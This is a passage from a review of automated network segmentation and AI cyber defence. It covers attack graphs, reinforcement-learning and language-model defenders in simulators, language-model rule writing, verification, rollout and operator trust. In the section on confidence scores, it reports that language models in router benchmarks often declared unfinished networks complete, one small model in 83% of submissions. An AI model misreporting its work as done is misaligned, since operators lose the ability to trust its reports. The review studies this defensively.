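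The program measures risk by the attacker's best single sequence of steps and treats the attack as over if any step fails, so it can undervalue a fix. Suppose attackers have two independent routes to the clinic's database, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker who fails on one route can try the other, so the true chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, but the program calculates 50%. If the clinic can patch only one route, the patch lowers the true chance to 50%, but the program's estimate doesn't change, so the patch appears to have no benefit.

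Speicher and colleagues accepted this simplification because the full calculation was practical only for networks of up to about 25 hosts (devices with a network address). With the simplification, their program solved more than half of the test cases with up to 800 hosts, within limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. A generator produced the test networks, which averaged five flaws and five possible fixes per host. The researchers measured whether the program finished, but did not compare the quality of its recommendations with an expert's.

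The probabilities come from public ratings of how complex each flaw is to exploit. The paper assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to low, medium and high complexity. This order seems reversed, since low-complexity flaws are the easiest to exploit. If the program used the printed order, it would have protected the network against the wrong flaws first.

The program accounts for the mission only through the prices of the fixes. One fix in the example is a firewall that blocks web traffic from the Internet to the zone containing the public web server. This would stop the attack but also take the website offline, and the program counts only the price of 100 units. The operator can delete such a fix from the list or make it narrower, but has to notice the problem before the program recommends the fix.

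### Learning by trial in a simulated network

The methods described so far choose defences before an attack. In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to respond while an attack is under way. It tries actions in a simulated network, receives points or penalties for the results, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher total scores.

Many researchers compare such programs in CAGE Challenge 4, the fourth in a series of public competitions. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its network as two deployed networks, a headquarters, and a separate contractor network where the attacker starts. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone, and the headquarters has public access, administrative and office zones. Each of the four deployed zones has its own defending program, and a fifth program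 protects the whole headquarters (*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2024). Simulated users work throughout the network and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. The defenders can remove the attacker from the deployed networks and the headquarters, but never from the contractor network.

The permitted traffic and the penalties both change as the mission moves from planning to two active phases, in which some operational zones become isolated. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), certain failures in the contractor network carry a 5-point penalty in one phase and none in the other two. The defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a system. Blocking everything is therefore a poor strategy, and this challenge tests mission impact better than counting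 only intrusions would.

The earlier challenges were simpler. In the second, which Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the attacker follows one of three scripts. One takes the shortest route to an important server and another does nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning program in the series lost an average of 8.09 points in 100 steps against the shortest-route attacker. Losing the server costs 10 points per step, and the researchers concluded that, on average, the server was never compromised. But an average this low doesn't rule out rare failures. If the attacker held the server for 20 steps in 2% of the runs, the average loss would rise by only 4 points. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), learning programs did less well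 in the third challenge, where the best entries used hand-written rules.

The most thorough check of recent results comes from Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, in runs of 500 steps. They then replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrates on causing damage. Scores closer to zero are better.

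| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | Score against the changed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The published scores held up, but both defenders lost about six times as many points against the changed attacker, which took the same actions in different proportions and returned more often to devices it already controlled.

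Any defender would probably lose more points to such an attacker, so the extra losses alone do not prove that the two programs had adapted too closely to the standard one. Rice and colleagues also tested a simple rule-based defender that always knows which devices the attacker holds. Judging by their percentages, it scored about −275 against the changed attacker. Most of the extra loss was therefore avoidable in principle, although no real defender has complete information.

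H-MARL Expert scored higher than KEEP against both attackers. But about 40 points of the 51-point gap against the standard attacker come from a one-point penalty each time a defender restores a device. The penalty is the same for every device, although restoring the clinic's only ultrasound machine on a busy morning would do far more harm than restoring one of its six office computers. Realistic penalties could therefore change the ranking.

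Small differences in score mean little. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, which is less than the standard error of KEEP's average over 100 runs, about 6.3 points. Scores also vary between training runs, ranging from about −190 to −317 when Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its training program.

One way to defend against an attacker who adapts is to train attacker and defender together, as in coevolution. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* applies coevolution to CAGE Challenge 4. In the comparison in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, a combination of reinforcement learning and evolutionary search performed best when attackers and defenders learned at the same time.

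### Language models as defenders

A program trained by reinforcement learning usually has to be retrained when the network changes. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, tested whether using a general language model could avoid this retraining. They ran the tests on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A planner chooses which part of the network to defend for the next five steps, and an executor then places a decoy, isolates a host or does nothing. They trained the reinforcement learning programs separately for each network but gave the language models no additional training.

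The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker achieved its final aim of disrupting a server.

| Planner | Executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reinforcement learning | 16.45% | 3.20% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.45% | 5.75% | 14.10% |

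The larger Llama model did very well when it controlled both levels, while the smaller one was not much better than reinforcement learning on the largest network and worse on the other two. Specialist training did not guarantee success, since a cybersecurity model of the larger size allowed disruption in 0.05% of steps on the smallest network but 11.60% on the largest.

The executor's choice of action seems to matter more than the planner's choice of area. On the largest network, the trained executor got identical results with each of three language models as its planner. The researchers did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor, which would have separated the two effects more clearly.

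These results don't measure the harm done by the defence. The simulator's reward includes a penalty of 10 points for isolating a healthy host, but Doppalapudi and colleagues report only how often the attacker spreads, succeeds or fails. A defender that isolated every host at the start could score almost perfectly on these measures while stopping all work. The study also doesn't compare its defenders with a simple rule, such as isolating any host that triggers an alert. The results are good evidence that a capable model can stop this attacker, but until somebody publishes how many healthy hosts each defender isolated, they are weak evidence that an organisation could work normally under its protection.

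The attacker followed the same script throughout, and each result comes from 20 runs with one common random seed. The language models handled a network 67 times larger without new training, but the experiment did not test them against an attacker that noticed the decoys and changed its approach.

### From simulation to real networks

All the scores in this section come from simulations or mathematical models. Rice and colleagues know of no working organisation that responds to attacks with a defender trained by reinforcement learning. They say the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds, which run real software on virtual machines.

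The simulators omit much of what makes defence difficult. Doppalapudi and colleagues' defenders had three kinds of action and could not patch a flaw, change a firewall rule or ask the user of a suspicious computer what had happened. The standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 chooses its next action from a short table of fixed probabilities. The users in that simulation are also programs, whereas real clinic staff who lose access to the records might telephone a colleague or write on paper, which would reduce the harm, or share a password, which could increase it.

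Errors in a simulator can also affect what a program learns. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the second CAGE challenge, some of the defender's actions did not work as intended and some of its observations missed break-ins. The fourth challenge discards, without notice, any command sent to a defending program that is still busy with an earlier action. If the command was to restore a device, the simulator still deducts points for it. KEEP avoids this by checking whether it is busy, and it lost about 100 more points per run when Rice and colleagues switched the check off. A defender could therefore score badly because of a rule that has no counterpart on a real network.

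These studies come closest to testing transfer when they change conditions inside a simulator. Doppalapudi and colleagues changed the size of the network, and the best language models kept their performance. Rice and colleagues changed the attacker's habits, and both trained defenders' losses increased sixfold. They also cite earlier work on other tasks in which reinforcement learning results depended on random seeds and small implementation details. Moving to a real network would change the size, users, alerts and attackers all at once, so the sixfold increase in losses is the more relevant warning.

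Supporters of simulation rightly argue, and Rice and colleagues accept, that nobody can train a program by letting intruders loose on a working network thousands of times. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* adds that testbeds can be slow and full of irrelevant detail, and that a simulation can reveal attacks that defenders have not foreseen. The environment behind the CAGE challenges also lets researchers test a trained program on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, as a step between simulation and a working network. These tests could show whether the program's actions work on real operating systems and how long they take, but not how staff or a determined attacker would react.

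The argument is strongest when a person can check the result. If AVAIL finds a damaging attack pattern, the clinic's administrator can check whether the attack would work on the clinic's network, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. But when a defender trained in the simulator wrongly isolates the patient database during surgery hours, the clinic discovers the simulator's mistake only when its doctors lose access to the records.

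## Rules drawn from observed traffic and language models, and checks before enforcement

A program can learn segmentation rules from the real network instead of a simulator, by watching traffic for a few weeks and assuming that the traffic it sees is the traffic people need. This suits an organisation without a mission map, because nobody has to list the dependencies by hand. But the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the recorded traffic, so the operator needs ways to check them before they block anything.

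### From a traffic record to a list of rules

The program first records the source, destination, port and time of every connection. It then groups devices that behave alike, such as the clinic's six office computers, and proposes a list of permitted connections for each group. Once the operator accepts the lists, the firewalls block all other connections.

Suppose the clinic records its traffic for 30 days. An intruder has already taken over the security camera and uses a stolen login to copy patient records from the database server every night.

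| Connection | Days seen | Legitimate? | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers to the records application | 22 | Yes | Permit |
| Ultrasound machine to the office computers | 20 | Yes | Permit |
| Database server to an outside backup service | 0 | Yes, once a quarter | Block |
| Camera to the database server | 30 | No | Permit |

The program gets the last two connections wrong. The backup runs once a quarter, or about every 91 days, so a 30-day record has a 30/91 = 33% chance of including it. If the record misses it, the next backup fails, perhaps without anyone noticing. If ransomware then locks the database just before the following backup is due, the clinic would lose almost six months of records instead of three.

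A 92-day record would include the backup but could still miss the annual accounts. It would also leave the network open for longer while the program records traffic. Ignoring rare connections would make things worse, because the intruder's connection is the most regular one in the table. Spies often stay for months, so they could easily be present on every day of a month-long record.

Grouping helps with some gaps in the observed traffic. If one receptionist was on holiday for the whole month, her computer still gets the same permissions as the other five. But grouping also spreads mistakes. If an intruder on one office computer regularly contacts the camera, the program may let all six do so.

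*An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026), which deals with connected industrial equipment, adds a risk score to the grouping, from 0 for typical behaviour to 1 for very unusual behaviour. Devices in the same group may communicate only if the group's risk is low. This could stop an intruder who arrives after the program has learned what is typical, but is less likely to stop one who was already present during that learning. One option in the paper is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores. With the 95th percentile, about 5% of groups would count as high-risk even when nothing was wrong.

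### Removing rules that help an attacker

A list of observed connections shows how people use the network, and they may use it far more freely than they need to. In *Optimizing network microsegmentation policy for cyber resilience*, Noel, Swarup and Johnsgard (2023) start from such a list and search for connections to remove. Their program is part of MITRE's Adaptive Resiliency Experimentation System (ARES).

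The operator tells ARES which devices an attacker controls or probably controls, and which devices matter most. ARES then marks every permitted connection that leads to a service with a known vulnerability. These connections form an attack graph.

To count the attacker's routes, ARES writes the graph as a table of numbers, A. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an attacker on device i can attack device j directly, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives the number of longer routes:

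number of routes from i to j with exactly k steps = entry (i, j) of Aᵏ

ARES prioritises blocking short routes because they take the attacker the least effort. It balances this against the mission impact, the sum of the weights of all blocked connections. Each weight represents how much the mission needs that connection.

In the clinic, an attacker on the receptionist's computer might reach the database server directly or through the website server. Suppose the direct connection has a weight of 10 because staff use it all day, the connection from the receptionist's computer to the website server has a weight of 1, and the connection from the website server to the database has a weight of 3. If only security counts, ARES has to block the direct connection and one of the other two, which stops the receptionist's work. If the mission counts for more, ARES may block only her connection to the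 website server, which has the lowest weight. The attacker can then still reach the database directly.

This improves on the 2017 search program by Wagner and colleagues, whose mission score ignored blocked connections. It is also fast. In a test network where a team of mock attackers held three devices and wanted to reach two others, 88 vulnerable connections lay on the possible routes, giving 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) combinations of blocked and permitted connections. A genetic algorithm with 400 candidate designs converged on a solution within 100 generations, in 14 seconds.

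The weights are the weak point of this approach. Noel and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use traffic volume to estimate what the mission needs. At the clinic, the camera's video would then get more weight than a doctor's query about a patient's allergies. The intruder's nightly copying would also get a high weight, because it moves a lot of data. Since the intruder uses a stolen login instead of a software flaw, the connection would not appear among the attack steps, so nothing would lead ARES to remove it.

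An operator can avoid some of this by specifying in advance which connections must stay open. MITRE's *Optimizing network microsegmentation policy for cyber resilience* (2024), a summary of the patent on the method, includes minimum requirements for mission availability. The clinic could require that doctors can always reach the records, whatever the weights. The published results cover how many routes the search blocks and how fast it runs, but not how real attackers fared against it. The researchers describe ongoing exercises with mock attackers on the test network.

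### What happened to two real networks

Some evidence comes from working organisations. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues examined the firewall rules of a university and a care organisation after both had introduced microsegmentation. They report that it doubled the number of devices an attacker has to go through. One of the four researchers works for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation software.

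The researchers did not measure the networks before the change. They assumed that every device could originally reach every other on any port, so that an attacker needed exactly one step to get anywhere. The figures for the university, which had 300 devices, were:

| Measure | Before (assumed) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs allowed to connect directly | 90,000 | 4,045 |
| Pairs connected directly or through other devices | 90,000 | 84,970 |
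| Average steps between connected devices | 1 | 2.14 |

At the care organisation, the average rose to 2.17 steps. The doubling is measured against the most open network possible, and it largely reflects how the two organisations arrange their software. A user's computer connects to a web server, which connects to an application server, which connects to a database, so reaching the database takes two or three steps.

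The rules forbid over 95% of direct connections, but 94% of device pairs at the university and 73% at the care organisation remain connected through other devices (second row of the table). Basta and colleagues attribute the university's higher figure to shared management services, such as those for logins and backups, which have to communicate with almost everything. An attacker using these indirect routes would still have to break into each device along the way. Dube's segmentedness measure does not count indirect routes, so it would give the university a score above 0.9.

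The researchers also built an attack graph for the university from a scan for software flaws. The rules cut the number of shortest attack paths from about 1.6 million to 3,455. The very shortest still had two steps, and their number fell only from 359 to 265. The paper's summary table shows the average path growing from 5 steps to 10, but its counts of paths by length give an average of about 9.6 steps before and 5.0 after, so the two columns are probably swapped. A shorter average doesn't mean the network became easier to attack, since the rules mainly removed long, roundabout paths, but it does mean this part of the study doesn't support the claim that the average path length doubled.

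The estimated probability of an attacker succeeding on each device fell by an average of 20%. For one device, it fell from 0.80 to 0.64. This is probably closer to what the university gained than the 99% fall in the number of paths, because an attacker needs only one path that works.

Basta and colleagues also say that the software automatically identifies and blocks illegitimate connections, but the study did not check the blocked connections against a list of those that staff needed. Blocking a needed connection, such as the quarterly backup, would also have improved every figure in the table.

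### Rules written by language models

Instead of deriving rules from traffic, an administrator can describe a rule in a sentence and use a language model to help write it. In *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025), the model only fills in a form with the source, destination, protocol and other details, and an ordinary program turns the form into firewall commands. A separate check rejects incomplete rules and any rule that lets everything reach everything.

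About 85% of the hand-made test cases passed. To pass, both the form and the commands had to match the expected answer exactly. Most failures came from ambiguous requests or from unusual features of the firewall's command language. The safety check stops only the crudest mistakes. For example, if the model wrote a rule giving the office computers access to every port on the database server, instead of just the records application, the check would not stop it.

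Staff rarely phrase requests as precisely as administrators do. Someone at the clinic might write only that the ultrasound pictures won't open. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 450 requests, some this vague and others clearer, set in a fictional university. Five network experts devised the cases. A model had to work out who needed access to what, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected rule exactly.

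The best model, GPT-4.1, got 96.9% right and the weakest got 24.2%. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the request named the user and the service, and got 94.7% right when the request only implied what was needed. It had generated the fictional university's users, devices and services, which might have helped it, but Qwen3.5-122B came close with 95.8%. Network size also affected accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83% on a small network to below 20% on a large one, and recovered to over 80% when a search program first picked out the relevant users and devices.

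An accuracy of 96.9% still means 14 wrong rules in 450. The score counts a rule that grants too much access the same as one that grants too little, but staff would report missing access within the hour, while unnecessary access could stay in place for years. Wessner and colleagues therefore require approval from the people responsible for both sides of a connection, and each request can change the rules of only two groups.

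Other work suggests that language models often grant too much access. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model 47 loose descriptions of who should have access. Most of the resulting policies allowed some requests they should have refused and refused some they should have allowed. When the researchers read the policies, they found them too broad, which they blamed on the vague descriptions. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives an example of excess access that someone reading a policy could easily miss. A model asked to let developers read project files might open every folder whose name begins with "project-" instead of only the one called "project-data".

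### Models that configure and repair whole networks

Writing one rule is easier than changing a network of devices that depend on each other. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026), three free chatbots each produced settings for a small set of routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. ChatGPT's first answer worked fully, Gemini's nearly did, and Le Chat's had gaps. The researchers have not yet tested access rules or firewalls.

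*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by placing models in emulated networks that run real router software. The models could inspect the devices, enter commands and check the results for up to 20 turns. Hidden tests then examined how the network behaved. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed every test in 85.2% of 480 tasks. Its average score on the individual tests was 96%, which alone would not show that about one network in seven still failed at least one test.

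A model could pass every test and still open an unrelated route, because the tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task expressly forbids it. This matters a great deal for segmentation, which consists mostly of blocking connections that should not exist.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) checked for such side effects. They generated working networks with between 20 and 754 devices, introduced up to eight faults in each, and asked models to find and repair them. The faults were hard to find because they affected, on average, less than 1% of about 16,000 lines of settings. A verification program then compared each repaired network with the original, including which parts should be unable to reach each other.

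GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, completely repaired only 25.5% of the 231 networks without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus did so for 24.3% and caused less than half as much new damage. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike the models in the study by Liu and colleagues, they had to answer without testing their repairs, so the gap between 25% and 85% reflects different tests as well as different abilities.

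A success rate can also include corrections that the reader doesn't see. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested language models on writing intrusion detection rules. Large models produced valid rules up to 90% of the time, but only 22% of the rules from the model with the best syntax were valid at the first attempt. The rest needed error messages and another try. A valid rule is only one that the software can read, so it may still detect the wrong thing.

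There is less evidence from live use. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) reports that, on a large demonstration network, a model generally issued correct commands to devices from different manufacturers. Participants mostly used it to look up the state of the network, which is much safer than changing it. None of these studies tested a model on dividing a working network into enclaves.

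### What a confidence score would have to mean

A product that proposes rules may attach a confidence score to each one. Suppose a vendor's program gives the clinic's camera rule a score of 95%. The score is useful only if the vendor can say what has a 95% chance of being true. It might be that the camera will contact the database again tomorrow, that the two devices belong to the groups the program put them in, or that the clinic needs the connection. A record of the connection on 30 days out of 30 can justify high confidence that it will happen again, but it doesn't show whether the clinic should allow it.

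The score an operator uses to decide whether to accept a rule should be the probability that the rule permits what the mission needs and no more. The vendor could test the scores by collecting many rules scored at 95% and having people who know the networks check them. If the scores are accurate, about 95 in every 100 of those rules should be right. The networks in the test would need to resemble the clinic's, and the results should separate rules that permit too much from rules that block too much.

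Even an accurate score can mislead when there are many rules. If the program proposes 40 rules, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the clinic should expect two mistakes on average. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The router tests include a rough check of this kind, because the models had to decide when they had finished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in its best setting, was wrong about 4% of the time when it submitted a network as complete. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was wrong in 83% of its submissions when it reasoned at length before acting. A model's statement that a job is done can therefore be good evidence or almost worthless, and an operator can't tell which from the statement alone.

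### Verifying which devices can reach which

The safest checks come first because they don't touch the network. A verification program reads the proposed settings of every router and firewall, works out where they would send each kind of traffic, and compares the result with the operator's requirements. The clinic might require that every office computer can reach the records application and that only that application can reach the database. Verification covers every packet the settings could allow, not just the few cases that a test with sample traffic would try.

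Batfish, a widely studied program of this kind, models how routers exchange information, derives the paths traffic would take, and checks them against rules such as "no packet from A reaches B" (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*). *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced it, reports a trial on two large university networks in which Batfish found many violations of three basic properties. The operators confirmed that most were mistakes and fixed several within a day.

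Verification also helps language models. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same 231 faulty networks, with and without letting them check their repairs as they worked. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the requirements that were broken at the start or by the repair.

| Model | Verification during repair | Requirements restored | Requirements newly broken |
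|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Both models did less new damage with verification, although GPT-5 mini also repaired less, perhaps because its changes became more cautious. The experiment favoured verification in one respect, because the verifier had a complete list of what the network should do, which a real operator does not have. That list came from the version of the network without faults, and the final marks were based on it too.

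This is also the main gap in verification at the clinic. The program will reject the intruder's rule if somebody has written down that the camera must not reach the database, but it will pass the faulty list if nobody has written down that the database server must reach the backup service. An operator should therefore ask what a vendor's verification covers. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli also use Batfish, but only to check that the commands are readable and refer to things that exist. They leave the question of which devices can reach which others to future work.

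Verification also depends on a model of how the equipment behaves. Asadli and colleagues note that such models are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and that analysing settings alone cannot diagnose brief faults or slow connections. A ban on direct traffic also does not rule out an indirect route through a device that an attacker has taken over, as the university's 94% figure shows. An attack graph is better for checking for such routes.

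### Replaying old traffic and monitoring new traffic

In a replay, a program runs past connections through the proposed rules and lists the ones they would have blocked. This catches mistyped addresses, rules in the wrong order and a language model's misunderstandings. If the clinic replays the same 30 days it drew the rules from, it will find almost nothing, because the rules permit everything in that record by design. A firewall log from the previous quarter would be a much better test, since it would contain the missing backup.

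But a replay can find only rules that block too much. It would not flag the camera's connection to the database, because that connection passes every time. To find rules that allow too much, the clinic could add connections that should fail, such as one from the website server straight to the patient records, and see whether the rules stop them.

The next check runs the software on live traffic in monitor-only, or permissive, mode, which reports violations without blocking them. This reveals dependencies that have appeared since the recording, such as a new laboratory system. If the recording missed the clinic's quarterly backup, the backup must fall within the remaining 61 days of the quarter, so monitoring for the next 30 days gives about an even chance of seeing it. It would be more reliable to ask whoever manages each system about monthly, quarterly and annual tasks, and to run those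 tasks once during the trial.

Monitor-only mode gives no protection, and the intruder on the camera causes no alert because the rules already permit the connection. A new intruder would cause an alert, but an administrator who has spent two weeks adding forgotten dependencies to the list may mistake the new intruder's connection for another dependency and permit it. Each addition should therefore have a named person who can explain what it is for.

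### Staged rollout and rollback

Some faults appear only when the rules start to block traffic. A program might freeze while waiting for a reply that never comes, or the firewall software might fail. The operator can limit the damage by enforcing the rules on one enclave first, preferably one whose failure would not be an emergency, and extending them to others if nothing breaks. The clinic could start with the camera's connections and leave the patient database until later.

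A central system that sends settings to every device at once removes this protection. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, had an outage for this reason on 18 November 2025, which Asadli and colleagues cite as an example of the harm caused by misconfiguration. In the company's report, chief executive Matthew Prince traces the outage to a change in a database's access permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sent the file to machines across its whole network, and the software failed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit.

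Loading the file on a few machines first would probably have prevented this, since the software failed as soon as it read the file. Checking which devices can reach which would not have, because the file contained no rules about that. An operator who introduces firewall rules in stages should therefore do the same with the data files the firewall depends on, even if those files change every few minutes.

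The Cloudflare case also shows how a staged change can confuse people looking for a fault. Engineers were updating the database gradually while the company produced a new file every five minutes. Files from the updated parts of the database were faulty and the others were sound, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers first suspected an attack. They eventually replaced the faulty file with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the failures began.

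Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the rules, is the last safeguard. It requires a saved copy of the old settings and a way to reach the devices when the network is down. Some routers and firewalls undo a change automatically unless the administrator confirms it within a few minutes, which helps when a new rule locks the administrator out. Otherwise, somebody has to notice a fault and connect it with the change before a rollback can begin. At the clinic, a rule that cut doctors off from the records would be removed within minutes, but the rule that blocks the backup could remain until somebody needs the backup. Restoring the old rules at that point would not bring back the missing records.

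## When operators should rely on a recommendation

Checks such as verification and replay catch some faulty rules, but others reach the operator looking as sound as correct ones. The operator must decide which recommendations to accept, which to examine and which to refuse. Researchers studied this kind of decision among pilots and industrial operators long before automated network segmentation existed.

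### Trust and reliance

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. According to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), misuse occurs when people unknowingly violate an assumption that the automation depends on. The clinic would do this if it accepted rules learned from 30 days of traffic without realising that the program assumes 30 days are enough. The opposite error is disuse, or under-reliance, in which people reject help that the automation could have given them.

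Trust is an attitude that often accompanies reliance, the act of following a recommendation. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex to understand fully. But operators don't always act according to their trust. An administrator with forty proposed rules and one free afternoon may accept them all while doubting several. Another may think highly of the program and still refuse a rule because the doctors would complain. Operators can also rely on a recommendation partially, by accepting a rule for one enclave or for a trial month.

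An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, a system might be right about nearly all everyday connections but wrong about most of those that occur once a quarter. An operator with calibrated trust would readily accept its recommendations about everyday connections but question those about quarterly ones.

Following wrong advice is not always over-reliance. If a program is right 95% of the time and the operator has no sign that this case is different, accepting its advice is reasonable, although about one recommendation in twenty will be wrong. In automation bias, by contrast, the operator follows the advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

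### What a review is worth

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are faulty and 90 are sound. The operator reviews them all and rejects 6 of the faulty ones and 9 of the sound ones. Write F for the cost of accepting a faulty recommendation and S for the cost of rejecting a sound one. Compared with accepting everything, the review saves 6F and loses 9S, so it pays only if

6F > 9S, or F/S > 1.5

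Leaving review time aside, if accepting a faulty rule does less than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the clinic would do better to accept all 100 rules without review, even though the operator catches most of the faulty ones.

The clinic could also keep its present network, which amounts to rejecting every recommendation and gives a loss of 90S. With a review, the loss is 4F for the faults that slip through, plus 9S. The review is better only if 4F + 9S is less than 90S, or F/S is below about 20. If F/S is higher than that, the clinic should not use the program's advice until the program or the review improves.

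| Faulty recommendations | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Review beats accepting all if F/S is above | Review beats rejecting all if F/S is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 20 |
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 8.2 | 110 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 81 |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 12 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.0 | 9 |

In the last row, the operator rejects faulty and sound recommendations at the same rate, so the review is no better than choosing at random. This review never beats both of the simpler policies.

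Review becomes harder to justify as a program improves (second row), because the operator has fewer faults to find and more sound rules to reject by mistake. The remaining faults may also be subtler, which would raise the threshold further. Review of a very good program is worthwhile mainly where a fault would do serious harm. At the clinic, that would include rules about the patient database but probably not those about the car park camera.

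The time spent on review can reverse the answer. If rejecting a sound rule creates one hour of work for the clinic and accepting a faulty one creates four, the review in the first row saves 24 − 9 = 15 hours per 100 recommendations, before subtracting the time spent on review. It is worthwhile only if reviewing each recommendation takes less than nine minutes.

The operator can do better by reviewing only the rules most likely to be faulty. Suppose 10 of the 100 rules concern rare connections, and 7 of those are faulty, while only 3 of the other 90 are. With the same rates of rejection, reviewing just the 10 rules for rare connections would catch 4.2 faulty rules on average and wrongly reject 0.3 sound ones. Reviewing all 100 would catch 6 and wrongly reject 9. The smaller review would find 70% as many faulty rules in a tenth of the time.

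### How analysts respond to wrong verdicts

To use this calculation, an operator needs to know how often people reject faulty advice and how often they reject sound advice. The best measurement in security comes from a related task, sorting suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave each of 167 professional security analysts 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. A control group of 52 worked alone. Another 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's triage program, with a short reason for each. The remaining 59 received the emails in an order set by the program, without knowing this.

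The program had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added false verdicts. Each analyst's set included one malicious email that the program appeared to label "not malicious" and one harmless email that it appeared to label "malicious", with reasons chosen to sound plausible. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right.

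| Program's verdict | Analysts' error | Working alone | Seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Missed the attack | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Raised a false alarm | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Raised a false alarm | 35% | 14% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. A "not malicious" verdict more than halved the false alarms when it was right and almost tripled the missed attacks when it was wrong. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the program's "malicious" verdicts. That fits the data, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

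Bono recommends letting the program close the emails it considers harmless, as the product already did, so that analysts examine only the rest. When the program made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Under more pessimistic assumptions about the program's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about five-sixths of the gain came from the emails analysts no longer had to read.

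In the review-value calculation, 5 of every 100 "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong. Analysts who saw the verdict would catch 54% of these, or 2.7, and raise false alarms over 14% of the other 95, or 13.3. Their review is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 4.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so on that scale it is slightly better to accept these verdicts without review.

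For every 100 "malicious" verdicts, 20 would be wrong. Analysts would correct 9.2 of them but also dismiss 9.6 real attacks. This review is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least slightly more harm than a missed attack, which contradicts the scoring and most people's priorities. If a missed attack does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, the analysts should accept the program's alarms and review the emails it clears. The product divides the work the other way, which saves far more time because most reported emails are harmless. That division also makes sense where acting on an alarm causes serious disruption, but quarantining an email causes little.

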